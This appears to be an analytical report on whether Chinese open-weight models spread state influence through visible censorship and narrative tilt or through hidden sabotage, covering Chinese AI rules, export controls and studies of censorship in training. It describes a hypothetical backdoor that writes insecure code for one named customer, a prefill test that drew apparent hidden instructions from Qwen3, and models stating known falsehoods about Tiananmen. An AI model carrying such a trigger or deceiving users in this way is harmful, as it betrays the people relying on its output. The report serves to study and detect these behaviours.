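# Open political alignment versus hidden sabotage as forms of Chinese state influence through open-weight AI models

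## What is being claimed about open-weight models from China?

Qwen is a family of AI language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer without further contact with Alibaba. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described research in which Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of protests at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and in Hong Kong in 2019. Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping, was also off limits. Any user can discover this kind of censorship by asking the model about 1989.

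A sabotaged model could answer the question about 1989 in full and write good code for almost everybody, but produce a login page with a security flaw when its instructions name one particular customer. The customer's engineers would see a working page. To find the flaw, they would have to repeat the request many times under other customers' names and compare the results, which few would think to do.

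Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Some people conclude that the Chinese state will use open political alignment to exert influence through open-weight models, and that it does not need hidden sabotage. The question has become pressing because the strongest downloadable models are now Chinese. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of the model-sharing platform's figures by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Chinese models hold most of the top places for popularity among open models on the platform. It also reports that the leading open models match the best closed ones on some tests after two to five months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so any political alignment or sabotage built into it stays in circulation.

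### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. An open-weight model has weights that its developer publishes online, usually without the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also includes the freedom to modify and retrain the model in its definition. Companies often call these models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), prompted by Moonshot AI's release of the very large Kimi K3.1 Pro, explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. A programmer can read ordinary open-source software line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way.

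Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, picking up grammar, facts and whatever slant or gaps the collection has. Post-training then turns this predictor into something that answers questions, and refusals come largely from this stage. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps in post-training. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, to fit the model to their own security and content preferences.

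Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to remove. Lin also argues that the model is not neutral even before post-training, because it already reflects the norms and omissions of its pre-training data.

Training can continue after the developer releases a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. For example, a bank might fine-tune Qwen on its own customer correspondence. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that a small model can learn to answer like a large one. The new model can pick up the original's habits as well as its skills. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models distilled from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,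 inherit its censorship.

A derivative model is made by fine-tuning, editing or distilling an existing one, and is often released under a new name. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the US company Meta. Developers elsewhere now build on Chinese models too. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while 凤凰网 reports a Hugging Face figure of just over 170,000. Even the lower figure is large enough that a person can use a Chinese model without having chosen one. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) notes that many of the versions people run on personal computers are community derivatives, some of them advertised as no longer refusing requests.

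### Refusal, tilt and sabotage

A refusal is an answer that declines the question or gives no substantive reply. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* repeats a distinction between "hard" censorship, where the model will not engage, and "soft" censorship, where it evades or deflects. Both count as refusals, but the soft kind is easier to miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that models shifted from plain refusal towards deflection when asked in Chinese, so a test that only searched for apologies would undercount refusals.

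Narrative tilt is a systematic lean towards official Chinese positions in what an answer asserts, omits or recommends. The user still gets an answer, often a fluent and detailed one. China Media Project (2025) found a small example in what it calls preliminary research. Qwen's answer to a question about international communication showed clear steering in English but not in the other languages tried. Public attention went first to refusals and only later to tilt. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) contrasts the many reports of refusals that followed DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025 with two newer reports about Beijing-friendly answers. A refusal count is an unreliable measure of political control, partly because a model could refuse almost nothing and still tilt a great deal.

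Overt alignment covers refusals and slanted narratives that follow from published rules and that anyone can observe by questioning the model. Individual users may still not notice it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could meet Chinese government narratives in chatbots built on Chinese models without knowing where the models came from. Liu and colleagues add that outsiders can find and count deleted posts on a social network, whereas only the person who asked sees a model's refusal. Outsiders therefore have to question the model themselves to detect this alignment.

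Hidden sabotage is a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and conceals from its users, as in the imagined login page. It is often a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word or circumstance triggers it. Insecure code alone doesn't prove sabotage, because models write plenty of it by accident. Even a flaw that depends on the customer's name could in principle arise from a quirk of the training text.

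Both worries have been around for some time and are often raised together. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) discusses an argument by Nathan Lambert, who works on the competing open model OLMo. Lambert wrote that many companies will not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines, where the model cannot send information back to its developers. Because the training data is closed, he argued, nobody can conclusively rule out backdoors in generated code or the "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems". Willison remarked in passing that Qwen 3 certainly had fixed opinions about the status of Taiwan. One question to the model was enough to verify that remark, but no comparable question could have ruled out a backdoor.

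### The model and the app around it

People often quote tests of a chatbot as if they were tests of the downloadable model, but the two can give quite different results. Alibaba's Qwen website combines a set of weights with the company's hidden instructions, web search and filters, none of which come with the downloadable weights.

The clearest demonstration comes from Ablove and colleagues, who in March 2025 put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They asked each question five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", the Qwen model correctly answered Xi Jinping, but a separate filter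 replaced the answer, and the user saw a content security warning instead.

Filters of this sort can act before the question reaches the model, after a web search, or while the answer is appearing. Ablove and colleagues found that four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five runs. Blocking of answers was less consistent, and only 29 of the 349 questions that ever triggered it did so every time. This is as expected, because a model words its answer differently on each run and the filter reacts to the wording. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14. The researchers argue that companies add these older methods because post-training is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls by itself.

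The same complication affects programmers, who reach a company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes an experiment on company annual reports that encountered the problem by accident. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 purely financial questions to its model Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". Eight concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. When the experimenters sent the same requests through an intermediary service, Kimi answered all 20. They concluded that refusals depend on both the model and the route used to reach it, and that an absence of refusals on one route is no evidence about another.

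So the error can run in either direction. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got refusals or answers in line with Beijing's official narrative. These results describe what users of those services encounter, but do not show how much of that behaviour would remain in a downloaded copy.

Some censorship remains in the downloadable models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that a test of the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B found heavy censorship of political questions in Chinese. It also reports that SpeechMap, a public testing project, suspected an additional layer of censorship in the API of the commercial Qwen-Max. Lin describes censorship in both the official app and the weights of DeepSeek-R1. The app interrupts or overwrites answers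 on topics such as Taiwan, and the weights have a trained reluctance to answer, which outsiders have partly edited away.

Liu and colleagues note that restrictions in a company's serving software affect only that company's service, while restrictions in the weights can carry over to every copy of the model, wherever it runs. Any argument about influence through open-weight models therefore has to rest on tests of the weights, or at least on tests that can separate the effects of the weights from those of the surrounding software.

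### Three claims inside one thesis

The thesis that visible alignment makes sabotage unnecessary combines three claims, about likelihood, sufficiency and attention. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

The likelihood claim is that overt alignment is the more probable form of Chinese state influence through open models. Its proponents can cite public rules that companies must obey and the party's long-standing policy of information guidance, which means steering public opinion by selecting and promoting content as well as deleting it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency interprets the behaviour of Chinese chatbots in these terms. But "influence" in this claim could mean an effect, which requires only that foreign users receive slanted answers, or an aim, which requires that the state want them to.

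China Media Project suggests that the regulator and Alibaba may see English-speaking audiences as a priority target, as one possible explanation for the steering it found only in English. Liu and colleagues give an account that does not require this intention, in which a state imposes limits at home, a developer builds them into a model, and the limits remain when the model is used abroad. A slant that results from domestic compliance would still influence readers, but an analyst could infer much less from it about the state's intentions toward them.

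The sufficiency claim is that overt alignment serves the state's aims well enough to make sabotage unnecessary. Whether this is true depends on the aims. A model's answers about Taiwan might help if the aim is to persuade foreigners to see Taiwan as part of China, but not if it is to get into a defence contractor's network. The claim also needs evidence that politically slanted answers change minds. Even if there is no sabotage, the claim could be false, because the state might have avoided sabotage for other reasons, such as the commercial damage to Chinese developers if they were caught, or the availability of easier ways to break into a network.

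Finally, the attention claim is that risk assessors should put less effort into looking for sabotage and more into measuring political alignment. This recommendation doesn't follow from the likelihood of either behaviour alone, because assessors also have to consider how much harm each could do, how good the available tests are and what those tests cost. An unlikely backdoor in a power company's software might deserve more scrutiny than a near-certain political tilt in its customer chatbot. Someone who thinks sabotage quite possible could still favour spending more on testing for tilt, if those tests work and the existing tests for sabotage detect little. The right division may also differ between buyers, since a newsroom that summarises reports from Taipei has reason to worry about framing, while a firm that generates login pages has reason to worry about code.

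## What do Chinese rules require, and do they reach released weights?

In July 2023 seven Chinese government departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the regulation behind most claims about Chinese political alignment. It took effect on 15 August that year. It is one of a series of departmental rules that China uses to regulate AI under its general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview from April 2026.

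### The duties in the Interim Measures

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of twelve values, which runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness. An engineer could not build a filter from those values, but the article also lists more specific banned content. The list includes inciting subversion or separatism, endangering national security, "harming the nation's image", undermining national unity and social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Much of this would be familiar to a safety team at an American company, except for the ban on harming the nation's image, which an official could easily apply to a truthful account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

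Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its model generates. If illegal content gets through, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating it, correct the fault by measures such as retraining the model ("model optimization training"), and report to the authorities. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it.

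Article 17 adds requirements for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could sway the public or help people to organise. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, call these two steps the core regulatory requirements for such products. They also report that two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected to ChatGPT because they lacked licences required by earlier rules.

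The register has grown quickly. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by a think tank in Bratislava, gives 611 services and 306 apps for November 2025. By the end of that year the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 services and 955 apps as of 31 October 2026. Services file nationally with the CAC, while apps that directly call an already filed model only register with a local office. Neither figure is a count of separate models.

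### How a company shows that it complies

The Measures do not explain how to test a model for core socialist values. In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical criteria in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003. Companies filing a service were to assess it by the methods in this document and submit the report. The successor to TC260-003 is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in effect since 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

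Both list the same 31 risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values and nine are forms of discrimination. The others concern commercial wrongs, the rights of other people, and poor answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main thresholds did not change between the two versions:

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that could draw out a listed risk | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
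| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | All training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | All training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The standards keep the three banks of questions separate, although CEIAS describes the 5% limit as if it applied to harmless questions inside the 2,000-question set. Its criticism of the limit still holds, because the questions are not public and the companies most likely write them. A model could therefore pass while refusing many harmless questions close to a sensitive topic. A company also has some freedom over how political its test is, because each of the eight core-values risks needs at least 50 questions, or at least 400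 in all, and some of those risks concern pornography or terrorism.

The bank of questions that a model should answer matters more for narrative tilt than its size suggests. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model would fail if it declined every question about Chinese history, but it might also fail if it discussed the famine of the Great Leap Forward frankly and the company's assessors decided that the answer harmed the national image. The safest way to pass is to answer within official limits. The standard doesn't explicitly tell companies to do this, but it does ask them to bring answers into line with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

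The rules on training data apply before a model is trained. A provider must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A foreign news archive would be excluded entirely if one in ten of its articles fell into that category. TC260-003 also barred any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The training-data chapter of GB/T 45654-2025 no longer contains that ban, though providers must still filter all data before training and combine foreign sources "reasonably" with domestic ones.

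The most important line in either document for open-weight models may be the note that defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% pass mark applies to that content, so a company could not reach it by filtering a model's frank answers before they reach the user, as the Qwen website did with the question about China's leader. The Measures also support this reading, since the Chinese text, reproduced in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), introduces the list of banned content with 不得生成, "must not generate". The pass mark gives a company with a public chatbot a reason to change the weights through training, which the next section describes.

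It is less clear how strictly officials enforce these rules. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the refusal thresholds are now in an appendix labelled "for reference", although the 90% mark is in the main text. TC260-003 let companies assess themselves if their legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal review signed the report. The editors of Georgetown University's English translation of the 2025 standard consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast. CEIAS, by contrast, considers the standards more than advisory because a service needs approval before its public launch. Both could be right if officials enforce the political tests strictly but are lenient about, say, copyright records.

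GB/T 45654-2025 also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to remove any they find, for example by fine-tuning. The requirement protects Chinese providers against tampering by others, but it provides no evidence about what a state agency might order in secret.

### Does publishing weights count as a service?

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The article does not mention publishing model weights.

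The exemption was a deliberate change from the draft of April 2023, which named "research and development" in its statement of scope. The final text dropped those words, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所) shows in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), its comparison of the two versions. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) concludes that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies while they develop a model. The government's explanation of the scope, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, repeats the exemption but does not discuss downloadable models.

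On a plain reading, a laboratory that only posts weights online is not running a service that generates content, because the person who downloads the weights generates the content on their own machine. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through "programmable interfaces and other means", and a regulator could try to stretch "other means" to cover weights that people in China can download. But the phrase describes ways of providing a service, and it would be odd to call a file a service when its publisher has no further part in its use.

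The 2025 standard comes closest to covering released weights in its rules for models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The device must carry a security module that checks generated content against a keyword list, keeps logs, and receives updates whenever it connects to the network. These rules depend on a provider who stays in contact with the device, and someone who runs Qwen's weights on a disconnected laptop has no such provider.

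The Measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Nothing in Article 2 would stop a Chinese company from training a franker version of its model and offering it only abroad, and the rules do not require anyone to give a reader in Berlin the official account of Tiananmen. If a downloaded model gives that account anyway, the legal text alone cannot explain why.

### Why compliance may end up in the weights anyway

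The simplest explanation is that companies build one model for everybody. Alibaba publishes weights and also runs a public chatbot in China, which the Measures plainly cover. If that chatbot has to pass its tests on unfiltered output, Alibaba already has a compliant set of weights. A franker set for foreigners would need separate post-training, testing and maintenance. This explanation is an inference from the rules, and cost alone may not account for the choice, because post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training and a large company could afford to do it twice.

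Attracting customers in China is another possible motive. Under TC260-003, a company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model had to use one already on file. The requirement chapters of GB/T 45654-2025 do not repeat this clause, but the CAC's notice still reserves the lighter local registration for apps that call on a filed model, through an API "or other means". An open model that has already passed the political tests is therefore easier for a Chinese start-up to adopt. It is unclear from the notice whether running a downloaded copy qualifies as "other means", and a start-up that fine-tuned the copy heavily might well have to file for itself.

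Caution alone may explain the censorship. A Chinese company could expect trouble for publishing a model that discusses Xi Jinping's family wealth, whether or not Article 2 covers the release, particularly since people in China could download it too. This is the most speculative of these explanations and the hardest to test, because a company would release the same model whether it censored out of caution or to save money.

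The 2025 standard also gives companies a domestic reason to politically align their models' English answers. Its question banks must cover every language that the service supports, and it names English as an example, which TC260-003 did not. A company would thus have to test its English answers even if it had no foreign users, so English-language censorship is weaker evidence that the company had a foreign audience in mind. The rule does not explain why China Media Project found steering only in Qwen's English answer, since it also covers any other language the service supports.

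### Openness and control in 2026

Chinese leaders have so far let open releases continue while preparing the means to restrict them. In early July 2026, officials discussed new limits on overseas access to the most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported at the same time that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because Chinese open models were closing the gap with the best in the world.

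On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with some observers who took Xi's words as a promise that open releases would continue regardless of the risks. Right after the passage on openness, Xi urged people to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster also traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 government plan, when it could not have referred to today's language models.

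Webster also asks why no crackdown has come. The government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", so officials must have judged the releases up to that point an acceptable risk. China benefits considerably from them through goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, and cheap competition for the American companies that chip controls are meant to keep ahead. Webster doubts the common prediction that open models will alarm the party by helping dissidents, because anyone trying to reach the Chinese public online still has to pass identity checks and surveillance, and because the models carry "some degree of political discipline" in their weights. Webster finds the danger of cyberattacks on China a more plausible trigger. If Webster is right, censorship in the weights may help make open release tolerable to the party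 at home, even if it persuades no one abroad.

The government's next move came in October, when 商务部 (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. The draft does not address political content. It targets top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The controls would exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so models that people have already downloaded would not be affected.

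*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026), gives the ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply to new releases. Making a listed AI technology open source would count as an export that qualifies for an automatic licence, which is granted more or less on application. Foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an API or an app would not count as an export, but installing the model on local machines abroad would generally need a licence. The ministry gave cyberattacks and the need to keep AI under human control as reasons.

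Unlike the Interim Measures, this draft names open release as something the state regulates. An automatic licence is a light burden, but officials who grant licences can also begin to withhold them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues similarly that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The notice does not specify whether this duty covers posting weights under an open licence.

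DeepSeek has since set its own limits. On 3 December 2026 the company published a summary of its policy for managing serious risks (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). DeepSeek promises to keep releasing weights, but sorts models into three levels. It may freely release a model that poses less risk than the strongest open-weight models already available. A model at or above that level has to meet extra conditions, and one that reaches the level of the world's leading closed models needs a documented margin of safety. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) adds that an internal ethics committee must approve open releases above the lowest level. Before any open release, DeepSeek also repeats its tests with the service's safeguards switched off, to approximate the conditions in which outsiders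 will run the weights.

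## How does the official line get into a model?

Official Chinese positions can enter a model's weights at two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from web text that Chinese censors and state media have already shaped, which can happen without the developer intending or knowing it. In post-training, the developer chooses which answers to reward, and these can include refusals or praise for the government. To tell whether a bias in Qwen results from Chinese rules, researchers have to work out which stage produced it, and the model's answers seldom show this.

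### Pre-training on a controlled web

In pre-training, a model learns the wording that appears most often in its training data. Suppose a hundred Chinese web pages call China's political system a "people's democracy" and only two call it an autocracy, because censors deleted the other pages that did. The model will learn the first description as the normal one. The state influences the model both by filling the web with its own wording and by removing other people's.

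Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process through six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They began with CulturaX, a public training dataset built from large web crawls. They compared its Chinese-language pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

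More than 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset. The share was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24% among pages about meetings of the party's Central Committee. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text. The matches outnumbered copies of Wikipedia articles, found by the same kind of search, by 12 to 1. The researchers also give a ratio of 41 to 1, but that counts only pages on Chinese Wikipedia's own site while including copies of state text from anywhere on the web.

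Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team looked for signs that commercial models had memorised state phrases. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on newer models and found much higher rates of memorisation.

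To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, a small version of Meta's Llama trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions by continuing its pre-training on different Chinese documents: scripted news for the first, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates for the second, and other web pages for the third. Each version then received the same English-language post-training and answered 144 political questions about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than that of a Llama model without the extra pre-training.

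After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, Llama gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had the same effect, but weaker. After training each version on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages said yes. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

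This experiment is the causal part of the paper, because the versions differed only in the text they were trained on. It doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the state's articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by the last text they are trained on. In a commercial model, the same articles would probably be mixed into a far larger collection. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, although English answers shifted too.

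### The same question in two languages

If state text influences models mainly through the Chinese language, a commercial model trained on it should give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each prompt had used. Nine research assistants chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is about what random choice would give.

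When AI models did the judging, the gap was larger in bigger models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT produced the same pattern. These models are now old, but *Model Audit*, by the same team, repeated the test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that all nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

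The comparison shows that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason, since people writing freely in Chinese might also be more favorable to China than people writing in English. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. National pride alone would not explain that, although ordinary Chinese writers may have taken their views of those countries from state media.

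The audit of 37 countries is correlational. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers, so that local media would make up much of the text in that language. They found that in countries with less press freedom, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourable lean in the newer models. That is very strong, but countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including what their citizens dare to write online. The team accepts that each of its results could have a more innocent explanation and bases its argument on all six together.

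*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested seven Western models with identical Chinese prompts in Simplified and Traditional characters. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, and people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write in Traditional ones, so the researchers could compare two bodies of Chinese text without changing the language. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described farming, music and festivals, and ended with "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

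The overall results are less clear than that example. The researchers built a classifier to distinguish Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. It found that the output of four of the seven models resembled censored text more in Simplified characters than in Traditional. But one of those four, Llama 3.2, also differed between the scripts on random nouns, which the researchers had included as a control because nobody censors them. The output of the two Claude models resembled censored text more in Traditional characters.

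Ahmed and colleagues also counted any difference in refusals between the scripts as possible evidence of censorship. Six models showed a difference, but four of them refused more often in Traditional characters, the opposite of what mainland censorship should cause. The study is good evidence that some models answer differently depending on the script, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

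### Rewarding the approved answer

Post-training can produce the same positions more directly. During reinforcement learning, people or another model score the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown if refusals score better than frank accounts, and to speak positively about China's reputation if positive answers score best. Chinese rules give companies a reason to train for both, because they require a model to refuse some questions and answer others within official limits.

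In theory, pre-training and post-training have different effects. Tilt from pre-training should be strongest in Chinese, consist mostly of wording and emphasis, and appear in any company's model trained on the same web pages. Post-training should produce refusals, stock phrases and abrupt changes when a conversation approaches a forbidden subject, in whichever languages the developer covered.

In practice the traces overlap. A company that did its political post-training mainly in Chinese would also create a gap between Chinese and English answers. A company that filtered its pre-training data thoroughly, as Chinese rules require, might get a model that is evasive because it knows very little. The size of the language gap can also mislead. *Model Audit* warns that DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap is small only because its English answers are already strongly pro-China. Detecting such a model requires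 comparing it with other models in the same language, as *Cross-Model Audit* does.

The best-known evidence of deliberate post-training towards praise comes from the China Media Project (2026), which asked Alibaba's Qwen3 "What is China's international reputation?" Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers wrote the first sentence of that reasoning themselves. The sentence, written in the model's voice, was a reminder to recall its fine-tuning on what to say about China, and it began a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements, avoid criticism, use specific examples and write in English. Its answer praised China's record on climate change and its overseas building programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, and mentioned nothing negative.

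The researchers repeated the test several times and got the same list. When they replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, they got instructions to be neutral instead. They conclude that Alibaba trained Qwen3 for information guidance aimed at an international audience.

The planted sentence had already stated that such instructions existed, so the model may have produced a list that looks like leaked instructions simply because it was a plausible way to continue the text. This is particularly likely if its training data included news reports about Chinese AI censorship. The repetition shows that the continuation is stable, but not that anyone at Alibaba wrote those rules or trained them into the model. The one-sided answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it came after the planted sentence and the list.

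The other countries are a useful control, since Qwen3 did not promise to praise Belgium when given the same sentence about that country. But the China Media Project reports no test of a non-Chinese model. If Llama completed the sentence about China in the same way, the list would be weak evidence about Alibaba. The researchers caution that they are still testing the method.

The China Media Project's earlier test is harder to explain by pre-training. Qwen gave statements like the foreign ministry's when asked in English, but not in Chinese or Danish, whereas the Llama experiment suggests that the Chinese answer should have been the most official. However, the test used only one question, which is too few to establish a pattern.

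Researchers can also look inside a model instead of questioning it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked other prompts by how much the two models still differed on them. With Qwen2.5 as the suspect, prompts related to political censorship ranked higher than chance would predict. This suggests that Qwen2.5 processes those subjects unusually, but it does not show which stage of training is responsible. Where a company publishes both versions, comparing the same model before and after post-training would show this more directly.

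Qwen3 seems to have learned some facts in pre-training that it now withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but occasionally answer correctly. Casademunt concludes that the developer trained the models to suppress what they know. That is probably right, but a model trained on both the official and the uncensored account might alternate between them without being trained to suppress either.

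Liu and colleagues compared requests that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional place, and found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. The models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Training on state media is unlikely to make a model refuse the government's supporters, so this pattern looks more like a rule about unrest learned in post-training. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which stage produced it.

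### Tilt that nobody ordered

American models favour Beijing when asked questions in Chinese, even though the Interim Measures don't oblige an American company to make its model do so when answering a user in California. Waight and colleagues believe the state's influence on these models has so far been indirect and unintentional. Chinese developers also train on the Chinese web, so their models would probably favour Beijing to some extent even if the government had never regulated AI.

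American models can also be reluctant to criticise Chinese leaders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, covers ten models from six companies. In March 2026 the Board's researchers, working in English from Australia, asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. They used cloud services with the extra content filters switched off, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour more closely than tests of a chatbot would.

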